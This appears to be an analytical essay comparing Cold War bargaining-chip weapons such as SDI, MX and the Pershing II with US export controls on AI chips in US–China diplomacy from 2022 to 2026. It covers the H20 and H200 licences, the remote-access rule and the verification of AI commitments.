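SDI was only one reason START took so long. By December 1987 the two sides had settled most of the treaty's outline, including the ceilings on launchers and warheads and the halving of the SS-18 force, much of it from Soviet offers at Reykjavik. But they were still far apart on cruise missiles, which had also complicated the SALT II negotiations.

The Soviets wanted to limit cruise missiles at sea, because otherwise the United States could build an accurate new force outside the treaty. The US Navy planned to put conventional versions on about 100 submarines and 90 ships, which revived the old problem of telling conventional missiles from nuclear ones. Gorbachev warned Reagan in Washington that without limits "there won't be a treaty", but American officials considered the missile too valuable to trade. Moscow gave way on these missiles and on space weapons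 at the same meeting in September 1989. The two governments promised only to declare how many nuclear cruise missiles they had at sea and to keep no more than 880 each, with no way to check.

The bomber rules also favored the Americans. For up to 150 bombers, a B-52 that could carry 20 cruise missiles counted as only ten warheads, so 3,000 missiles could count as 1,500. A Soviet study estimated that under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads the United States could deploy over 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Washington dropped its proposed ban on mobile land-based missiles, but Gorbachev complained to Secretary of State James Baker that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds".

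Gorbachev signed START anyway because he thought small advantages meant little when each country could destroy the other. By the summer of 1991 he was also hoping for Western financial aid.

### Did SDI bring concessions or delay them?

The best case that SDI produced concessions rests on Reykjavik. Gorbachev made his largest offers there, including a cut of half the SS-18s, in a package meant to restrict SDI. He later dropped the restriction, but the offers became the basis of START, so in effect the United States got the concessions without limiting SDI. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, also believes the program played some part in ending the Cold War, although the United States never built the full system (Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*). He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but others agree with him.

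Podvig disagrees. He finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. It wanted to reduce nuclear weapons for its own reasons, saw missile defence as an obstacle, and was prepared to wait until Washington changed its mind. He also finds that SDI encouraged the Soviets to develop better missiles, which counts heavily against the argument that SDI gave Washington leverage. However, Podvig draws on the papers of Kataev, who worked for the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, and these cover weapons programs better than what Gorbachev privately hoped to get at Reykjavik.

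Podvig (2013) goes further, saying that SDI undermined disarmament "every step of the way" and was "counterproductive as a bargaining chip". The evidence for delay is fairly strong. Gorbachev accepted a 50% cut in principle in 1985, and the link to space weapons held up a treaty until September 1989. But the dispute over sea-launched cruise missiles lasted just as long, and the treaty took almost two more years after both issues were settled. Without SDI, START might have come a year or two earlier. The delay was also partly Moscow's choice, since it could have separated START from SDI in 1987, as it did with INF.

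Moscow's largest set of offers fits the trade model, because Gorbachev made it while he was still worried about SDI. But by the time he signed the treaties, he was less worried and had stopped asking for anything in return. SDI then had little value as a bargaining chip, and the Soviets made the cuts because they wanted them.

The program shrank as the Soviet threat did. In 1991 President Bush gave up on stopping a full Soviet attack and concentrated on limited ones, such as an accidental launch. Les Aspin, who as a congressman had bargained with Reagan over the MX, became defense secretary in 1993. That May he announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the SDI office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. According to GAO, the office's first priority was now defense against shorter-range missiles, and Brilliant Pebbles went back to being a research project.

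The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build a defence against smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. Russia did not carry out its 1991 threat to leave START I. It abandoned START II instead, but the two countries had already agreed in May 2002 to cut their deployed strategic forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each. In February 2004 Russia tested a gliding warhead, which it described as an answer to the new American defences. Soviet engineers had begun developing the warhead in 1987 to get past SDI.

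## How the Cold War record is read today

Of the eight American programs in this history, the United States traded away only two, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile, under a treaty that took effect. The table compares all eight. In several cases, the date when talks "turned serious" is a matter of judgement.

| Program | Why Washington started it | Stage when talks turned serious | What Moscow wanted | Main defenders at home | Outcome |
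|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | To defend missile and bomber bases | First two sites under way (1970–71) | Limits on defences, with none on its own missiles | Nixon, the Pentagon, half the Senate | Capped in 1972, closed by 1976 |
| MIRV | To beat missile defences and hit more targets | Flight tests nearly finished (1970) | Freedom to test its own | Nixon, Kissinger, the Joint Chiefs | Kept |
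| Air- and sea-launched cruise missiles | To strike the Soviet Union, and for leverage | In development (1974–75) | A 600-kilometre limit on range | Pentagon civilians, some allies | Kept, with loose limits |
| Neutron warhead | To stop tanks with less damage to towns | Awaiting a production decision (1978) | A mutual ban, separate from other weapons | The Army, and Bonn for a time | Deferred for almost nothing, then built and stored |
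| F-15 anti-satellite missile | To destroy satellites that tracked ships | In development (1978–79) | A right to attack "hostile" satellites, and later a ban | The Pentagon, Reagan | Cancelled in 1988 for nothing |
| Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles | To answer the SS-20 and reassure allies | Partly deployed (1985) | No such missiles in Europe | NATO governments | Traded in 1987 |
| MX | To threaten Soviet silos | In production (1985) | A freeze on new strategic weapons | Reagan, moderates in Congress | Halved by Congress for nothing, retired by 2005 |
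| SDI | To find a defence against missiles | Research (1985) | A ban, then confinement to laboratories | Reagan | Kept, then scaled back |

Support at home explains these outcomes better than a weapon's stage of development. MIRV, the air- and sea-launched cruise missiles and SDI all had powerful defenders, and the United States kept them. Safeguard, the neutron warhead, the anti-satellite missile and the European missiles met strong opposition from Congress or allied voters. Two of those four led to agreements, and the United States got almost nothing in return for the other two, so weak support seems to have made a trade possible but did not guarantee one.

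The difference may be that Washington kept a definite offer open for Safeguard and the European missiles. It never formally offered to give up the neutron warhead in exchange for the SS-20, and it refused to negotiate when Moscow proposed scrapping anti-satellite weapons. But with only eight cases, judging one or two differently would change the pattern.

### Whether leverage produced the treaties

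Woolf wrote her critique in 2020, when the first Trump administration wanted to replace New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range weapons, with one that included China. The administration's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said cutting American nuclear programs during the talks would give the initiative to Moscow or Beijing. If the talks failed, he said, the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Woolf replied that a large economy doesn't prove that voters would pay for an arms race, or that the armed forces would choose to spend extra money on nuclear weapons.

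Her main complaint is that people arguing from history start with a successful treaty, look backward for military spending, and credit the spending with the treaty. Since the United States was developing some new weapon throughout the Cold War, they can always find such spending.

Her best example is the START negotiations, which made no progress while US defence spending rose by 34%, from $317 billion in 1981 to $426 billion in 1986. Those who believe in leverage can fairly reply that weapons take years to arrive. But if the effect could come at any point in nine years of negotiation, it is hard to see what evidence would count against their argument.

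Cooper, replying to Woolf in 2025, admits that his evidence is circumstantial but thinks there are too many coincidences to dismiss. He adds that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power, which would make Soviet reform partly a result of American pressure. This is speculation, and he acknowledges that some recent scholars doubt that the arms race caused the Soviet economic collapse. His stronger argument is that budgets are a poor measure of what Moscow feared. SDI, for example, held up START even though it took only a small fraction of the US defence budget.

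Cooper says START led Washington to curtail MX production, but Congress had limited the missile to 50 in 1985, six years before the treaty was signed.

Woolf and Cooper disagree less than they seem to. Woolf accepts that the buildup may have contributed to START, and Cooper accepts that leaders, money and technology also matter. He thinks these factors are usually less important than the balance of power, and she disagrees.

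### Trade or advantage

Other historians doubt that these agreements were trades at all. Maurer notes in *War on the Rocks* that as governments declassify more documents, historians increasingly find that Washington used arms limitation to promote American advantages. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he separates three aims: disarmament, stability (limiting weapons that reward a first strike) and advantage over a dangerous rival. One treaty can serve all three because its supporters can want it for different reasons.

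His example is the ABM Treaty. Defense Secretary Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviets could build. By late 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for all 12 Safeguard sites, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold Moscow to the level Congress would allow. When senators seemed willing to fund more sites in 1970, the two men regretted the offer and pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site.

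Laird and Packard lost that argument, but the treaty let the United States keep one base for experience, continue research and withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. They saw the treaty as postponing a competition they expected to win, so "traded" is a misleading word for what they thought they were doing. It better describes the aims of Gerard Smith, who wanted to stop missile defences for good.

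James Cameron makes a similar case about START in *Negotiating Primacy*. He compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the 1991 treaty on five disputed issues:

| Issue | Who prevailed, in Cameron's view |
|---|---|
| New limits on missile defence | United States |
| Special cuts in heavy ICBMs | United States |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | United States |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | A compromise that favoured the United States |
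| Mobile ICBMs | Soviet Union |

The cuts in heavy missiles fell on one side because the two forces were so different. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviets had 75% of their strategic warheads on ICBMs and the United States had 24%. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

Cameron concludes that Washington prevailed because it could hold out longer while the Soviet economy weakened. That supports Cooper's view that relative strength matters, but the ability to wait is a different kind of leverage. The United States got its terms while giving up few of the weapons that worried Moscow.

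His scorecard may exaggerate the American victory. The Soviets opened with extreme demands, such as a ban on all long-range cruise missiles, so any realistic treaty would have looked like a Soviet retreat. Some Soviet officials also wanted the changes. Foreign Ministry experts thought relying on silo-based missiles was dangerous and welcomed a treaty that would push their military towards submarines, bombers and mobile missiles.

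Cameron argues in his 2020 essay that both superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, fearing that such challenges could lead to war between them. Neither side needed a bargaining chip to pursue this goal.

### Problems of method

Woolf points out that nobody can rerun 1969 without Safeguard. The next best test is to compare cases with and without a new American weapon, including the failures.

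| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New American weapon under way | ABM Treaty (1972), INF (1987), START (1991) | MIRV ban (1970), neutron warhead (1978), anti-satellite weapons (1979) |
| No new weapon to offer | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), New START (2010) | Most proposals to Russia and China since 2010 |

The usual argument for leverage cites only the cases in the top left box. Those in the bottom left are harder for it to explain. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return, and Moscow signed a ban less than three years later. But the Soviets then secretly expanded their biological program, so the case also supports distrust of one-sided restraint. Cooper explains agreements like New START by arguing that after the Cold War, Washington had so much economic, military and political power that it didn't need new weapons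 as leverage.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. The 1970 MIRV ban failed partly because the White House didn't want it, so it is weak evidence about whether leverage works. Whether a program counts as "new" is also debatable, and a different choice of cases could change what goes in the boxes.

Another difficulty is that historians have few documents from Moscow, so a single discovery can change an interpretation, as Maurer warns. Cooper attributes the Soviet change of mind about missile defence between 1967 and 1972 largely to American programs. But *Negotiating Primacy* reports that a Soviet scientific committee concluded in October 1967 that a national missile defence was infeasible, and that Moscow dropped the project. That gives Moscow its own reason to want limits in those years, though it could still have feared a better American defence.

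Officials' stated reasons are unreliable too, because they changed with the audience. Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed START in November 1981. The following April, as the nuclear freeze movement grew, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told him they needed a dramatic proposal to "put you on the side of the Angels". In a speech that May, Reagan made stability a central aim.

Moscow also changed its language, and in 1983 it began using "strategic stability" heavily to attack SDI. Gorbachev still used the term in 1991 to describe a treaty that he privately thought lopsided. A historian who relied on the speeches would conclude that both governments had wanted the same thing.

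### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier and stopped allowing inspections. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump instead wanted a "new, improved and modernized" deal that included China, according to the Associated Press article *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

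Cooper had published his advice the year before. He thought three administrations had tried combining restraint with invitations to talk, and that this had mostly failed. He wanted the United States to put 25 to 50 more warheads on its existing missiles as soon as the treaty expired, continue work on a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, and study a new heavy ICBM. He also wanted it to propose, at the same time, a three-way treaty with equal limits at or below current American levels.

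New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so an extra 50 would be an increase of about 3%. In the trade model, such a small increase would do the rival little harm. Its purpose would be to make Moscow and Beijing think a larger buildup was more likely.

It is hard to judge whether this approach has been tried, because Washington and Moscow stopped exchanging data on deployed warheads in 2023 and outsiders could easily miss a change of this size. Trump's order in January 2025 for a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, was more visible. Russia and China jointly condemned it that May. They may well want limits on it, as Moscow did with SDI, but Trump has promoted it as a shield for the country, not as something to trade.

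On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries had sat down together. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, and that the White House said they would hold talks on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi also proposed a system for communicating in a crisis. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the meeting's only result was an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

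An agreement to discuss crisis communication is weak evidence about leverage. Better communication would help all three countries and would not require any of them to give up a weapon, so they could agree to discuss it without pressure.

China still rejects talks on limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants them to make large cuts first. Its foreign ministry has called three-way disarmament talks unreasonable and unrealistic, and it suggests a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). Cooper had expected this refusal. China is behind and catching up, as the Soviets were when they refused a freeze in 1967.

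He thinks a limited American buildup would persuade Beijing that it cannot get ahead. The Soviet example suggests this might take longer than he expects, because Moscow accepted limits on missiles only after it had roughly caught up.

The equal limits he proposes would also do little to restrain China at first. The United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in 2024, so a ceiling at that level would let China almost triple its current number. A ceiling low enough to stop the Chinese buildup soon would require the United States and Russia to make the large cuts that Beijing is asking for.

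## Chip export controls in US–China talks, 2022–2026

The United States and China have not begun negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, but they have bargained several times over American controls on AI chips. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 as a security measure and did not offer to relax them in exchange for anything. Since 2025 it has relaxed some of them, twice during trade talks in which China was withholding minerals. As of late November 2026, neither government had announced an AI commitment made in exchange for a change in the controls.

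### What the controls restrict

Training a large AI system takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them with equipment that depends partly on US technology. The US rules of 7 October 2022 used this dependence. They required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, or equipment for making advanced chips. They also covered some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) notes that the rules did not cover older kinds of chip.

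The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the chip export controls, said they would limit China's ability to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. The bureau later described the target as chips "critical for military advantage". Three weeks before the controls came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. It is not obvious what concession would persuade a government with that aim to lift the controls, because lifting them would shrink the lead.

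The 2022 rules set their limit partly by how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed that loophole with a new measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some lower-scoring chips with high computing power for their area. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400. Its H200, made for other markets, scores about 15,800.

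### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on the risks of AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that they would compare views on risk but would not negotiate over technology controls. The Chinese delegation used the meeting to complain about the controls. Neither side made any concessions, and there was no second round under Biden.

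In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China got no relief on chips in return. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need, and China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minor metals used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the wider controls. The ban later gave Beijing something of its own to trade.

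### The H20 and rare earths, 2025

In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals used in the magnets of car motors and weapons. Within days the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned that the requirement could cost it $5.5 billion. In June negotiators in London agreed that China would resume shipping magnets and the United States would drop some of its recent restrictions.

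Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" used in the talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the deal on magnets. These statements were the closest American officials had come to saying that Washington had traded a chip control for a concession.

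Their accounts may make the exchange look simpler than it was. The two governments had already settled the magnet deal in June, without publicly mentioning the H20. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the change, and Lutnick also defended it as a way to keep Chinese developers using American technology. In August the administration agreed to issue the licences in return for 15% of what Nvidia and its rival AMD earned from these sales in China, so part of what Washington received for the licences came from American companies.

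China did not seem to value the H20 highly either. Its regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security worries. That August, the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted Washington to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory. Easing them would have helped Chinese firms build their own AI chips, but Washington did not agree to it.

The next exchange was clearer. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts that both sides shelved their new measures when Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that Washington delayed the subsidiary rule until 10 November 2026. The White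 House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to effectively eliminate the rare-earth controls and end retaliation against American chip companies. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

The subsidiary rule was a month old and affected many industries besides chips. Trump had said he might discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with Xi, but afterwards said the two had not discussed it. The main limits from 2022 and 2023 stayed in place.

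### Licensing the H200

The US loosened those limits five weeks later, apparently without a negotiation. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the money going to the US government. He said he had told Xi, who had responded positively. He did not name anything China would do in return.

The rule that followed in January (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Nvidia may ship at most half as many H200s to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. Sales to China must not cause shortages or use up factory capacity that American buyers need. Buyers in China and Macau must also check their own customers to avoid renting the chips' computing power to military or blacklisted users.

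China has not bought many H200s. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but there was a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were building on their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington had raised the ceiling from the H20 to the H200, which has more than six times the performance score, without any announced concession from Beijing.

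### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fortune (2026), citing the White House, reports that China agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. The two governments also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, Trump avoided confronting Xi over AI at this meeting and the next one.

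Xi came to Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. The leaders also agreed on more favourable tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The AI terms committed the two governments to talks without requiring any limits, so each side had little reason to offer concessions for them.

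In New York, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, also agreed in principle to coordinate on AI. Their agenda for November covered safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to the October 2023 rule, which barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China without saying whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there could sell the computing power to China.

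The Commerce Department released an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms:

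- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo.
- The limit counts linked data centres together and includes access through intermediaries.
- Chips already installed abroad can also need permission if their owner starts using them this way.
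- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Based on the H200's score, the limit would be about 760 H200s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a modest service, but not enough to train one of the largest models. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the requirement for the five countries. The rule also formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had never enforced.

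The bureau had previously said that the export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. The bureau now takes the position that renting this computing power to China has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026.

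Diplomacy seems to have affected the rule's timing. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent pushed for action for months, while Trump's efforts to win over Xi and advisers wary of a trade war slowed it down. Lutnick, whose department issues the rules, wanted a lighter approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), pointedly described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent prevailed hours before Trump left for Asia, after a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive strengthened the case for tighter controls.

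Washington had therefore held back a control for months without a stated concession from China. This comes close to unreciprocated restraint, although China was keeping its own mineral controls suspended over the same period. After the rule came out, American officials said that export controls were not up for negotiation.

### Threats, guardrails and the minerals extension

China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that the rule went against understandings between the two leaders. It asked Washington to return to consultation and said that if the United States persisted, "China will take countermeasures" (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry made a similar threat the same day.

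Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to CNA, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips. The readout included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "constructive" strategic stability. Xi said the two sides should manage their disagreements to prevent escalation, which the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets as a veiled reference to the new rule.

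American officials described firmer results the next day. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This went further than the Lima statement, which had covered only nuclear weapons. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

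Trump also talked about chips in public, though apparently not as part of a bargain. He suggested to Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. On 20 November he said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own. If Beijing believes his suggestion about Blackwell, it has less reason to make concessions for permission that it expects to get by waiting.

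On 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, three days before it was due to expire. The Straits Times points out that letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate for the chip rule, because China would not have had to announce anything new. The extension runs only to 10 January 2027, when the rest of the truce expires, so Beijing kept that option. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

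### AI commitments and chip controls compared

| Date | AI commitment | Change in US controls | What China did on trade and minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | Humans control nuclear use | Tightened | Banned some mineral exports |
| June–July 2025 | None | H20 sales allowed again | Resumed magnet exports |
| October–November 2025 | None | Subsidiary rule shelved | Suspended mineral and rare-earth controls |
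| December 2025–January 2026 | None | H200 sales allowed | Nothing announced |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | None announced | Agreed to mutual tariff relief |
| November 2026 | Guardrails promised, humans involved in major military operations | Tightened | Threatened countermeasures, then extended the mineral suspension |

As far as is publicly known, Washington has never changed its chip controls in exchange for an AI commitment. It relaxed them during disputes over magnets and rare earths, or on its own initiative, and each time received no promise about AI. When the two governments did agree on something about AI, Washington either left the controls unchanged or tightened them within weeks. So far it has used the controls to get minerals, and the AI commitments have been undemanding enough for both governments to make without concessions in return.

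The leaders may have reached private understandings. Beijing says the November rule broke one, but neither government has published a text that mentions remote access.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before the truce expires. Any relaxation of the controls will be harder to deliver after that, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and the new Congress meets in January. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst quoted by CNA expects Beijing to treat it as a red line. Comments on the remote-access rule are due by 19 January, so the administration could soften it through the normal rulemaking process if the two presidents reach a deal.

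## How far chip controls resemble bargaining-chip weapons

Officials have described both Cold War weapons and chip controls as bargaining chips, but a weapon threatens to harm the rival in the future, while a control withholds something from it now. This and several other differences affect what Washington could get for the controls and whether it would be wise to trade them.

### Withholding and threatening

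Moscow had to guess whether the United States would go through with Safeguard. The chip controls have already left Chinese companies short of chips, so Beijing has to guess how long they will last. The H200 licences and Trump's remarks about Blackwell give it reason to think Washington may relax the controls without a deal, so the Cold War lesson about doubtful programs applies fully.

The two cases differ more in what the owner gives up. When the United States destroyed its Pershing IIs, the Soviet Union became safer but gained no missiles. If the United States lifts a chip control, China gets chips it can use to compete with American AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as half of a strategy to widen the American lead in computing power. The other half is investment at home and abroad. A government with that aim would lose roughly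 as much from lifting the controls as China would gain. V, the value of the controls to their owner, is then close to C, the harm they do to the rival, which leaves little room for a deal both sides would accept.

The problem is worst when the concession concerns AI itself. If China promised to slow its most advanced AI work in exchange for American chips, the chips would make that promise easier to break. McGuire points out in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programs, and thinks the same rule should apply to AI.

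A concession on another subject avoids this difficulty. China's magnets and metals are useful to the United States whatever China does with the chips, which may be one reason Washington has traded controls for minerals rather than for AI commitments.

### China's own chips

Chip controls, like weapons, can provoke a counter-buildup. China is building its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less it will concede to buy American chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. China's foreign ministry did not mention the controls when it listed the results of the September summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with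 Biden. He attributes the change to growing confidence in Chinese chips.

Chinese suppliers may be winning a large share of a market that is much too small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster.

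The amount of computing power China needs is changing too. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, said in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that advancing the best models takes ever more computing power, while reaching any given level of ability takes less and less over time. The controls could therefore remain useful for holding back China's most advanced models but stop being useful for limiting ordinary uses. As with MIRV, the leverage from a technical lead is temporary. The Soviets took about five years to match MIRV, but nobody knows how long China will take to match Nvidia.

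### Chips that cannot be recalled

Under the INF Treaty both sides destroyed their missiles over three years, and either could have stopped if the other had cheated. Once H200s are in a Chinese data centre, Washington can refuse to sell more but can't get them back. China could therefore break its side of the bargain after receiving most of what it wanted.

Chips lose value as better ones appear. If the performance of the best available chip doubled every two years, today's best would have a quarter of the performance of the best chip four years from now. Washington could also sell chips in yearly instalments and stop if China broke its promise. Congress funded the MX missile in yearly instalments too, but it made the money depend mostly on Reagan's behaviour.

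Renting out computing power is easier to reverse than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer and keep the chips. The customer would still have any models it had already trained. Rented computing power may therefore be better to trade than chips, though the November 2026 rule restricts it.

### What each side could check

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could count SS-20s and watch the Soviets destroy them. A promise about AI is harder to check, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos. Outsiders can estimate the size of large data centres but can't see what the chips are doing, much as satellite images showed how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried. For verification, MIRV and the cruise missile are better precedents than the INF Treaty.

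Beijing could easily tell whether the United States had issued licences and delivered chips, but Washington would have trouble telling whether a Chinese company had slowed its research.

One possible answer is to put outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, calls this the key step in making commitments to slow AI development verifiable. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks American companies already give them less than full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Chinese companies would presumably be warier still of evaluators sent by a rival government. Moscow refused foreign inspectors in 1970 and accepted them in 1987, so such a refusal need not be permanent,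 but Moscow changed its position under a new leader.

### Lobbying in the opposite direction

Contractors had an interest in keeping Cold War weapons programs going, whereas Nvidia makes money if the government relaxes chip controls. When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales in 2025, Republican Senator John Kennedy told Semafor he thought "some CEOs talked the president into it" (*Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, 2025). Nvidia replied that the policy helped American technology, the economy and national security.

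Kissinger couldn't offer much of the cruise missile program because it had gained so many defenders. With chip controls, the main risk for Washington is instead that a president will give them up for nothing because a company at home has already persuaded him. The neutron bomb is a closer comparison, although Carter was responding to allies and his own doubts.

The controls have gained defenders too, some of them in the industry. In testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to keep the American lead in AI. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add further controls to the annual defence bill. If Congress writes the limits into law, the president won't be able to trade them away by issuing licences. The controls would then be entrenched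 by a vote rather than by factories and careers.

Nvidia still has influence, however. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned in November 2026 during a scandal over espionage and chips diverted to China. Within about a week, Trump had persuaded the board to bring him back, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. ChinaTalk now doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the remote-access rule.

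### Allies and smugglers

Other countries can weaken the chip controls by supplying China or letting someone else do it, much as NATO governments could weaken a bargaining-chip weapon by refusing to host it. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan hold important parts of the supply chain. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

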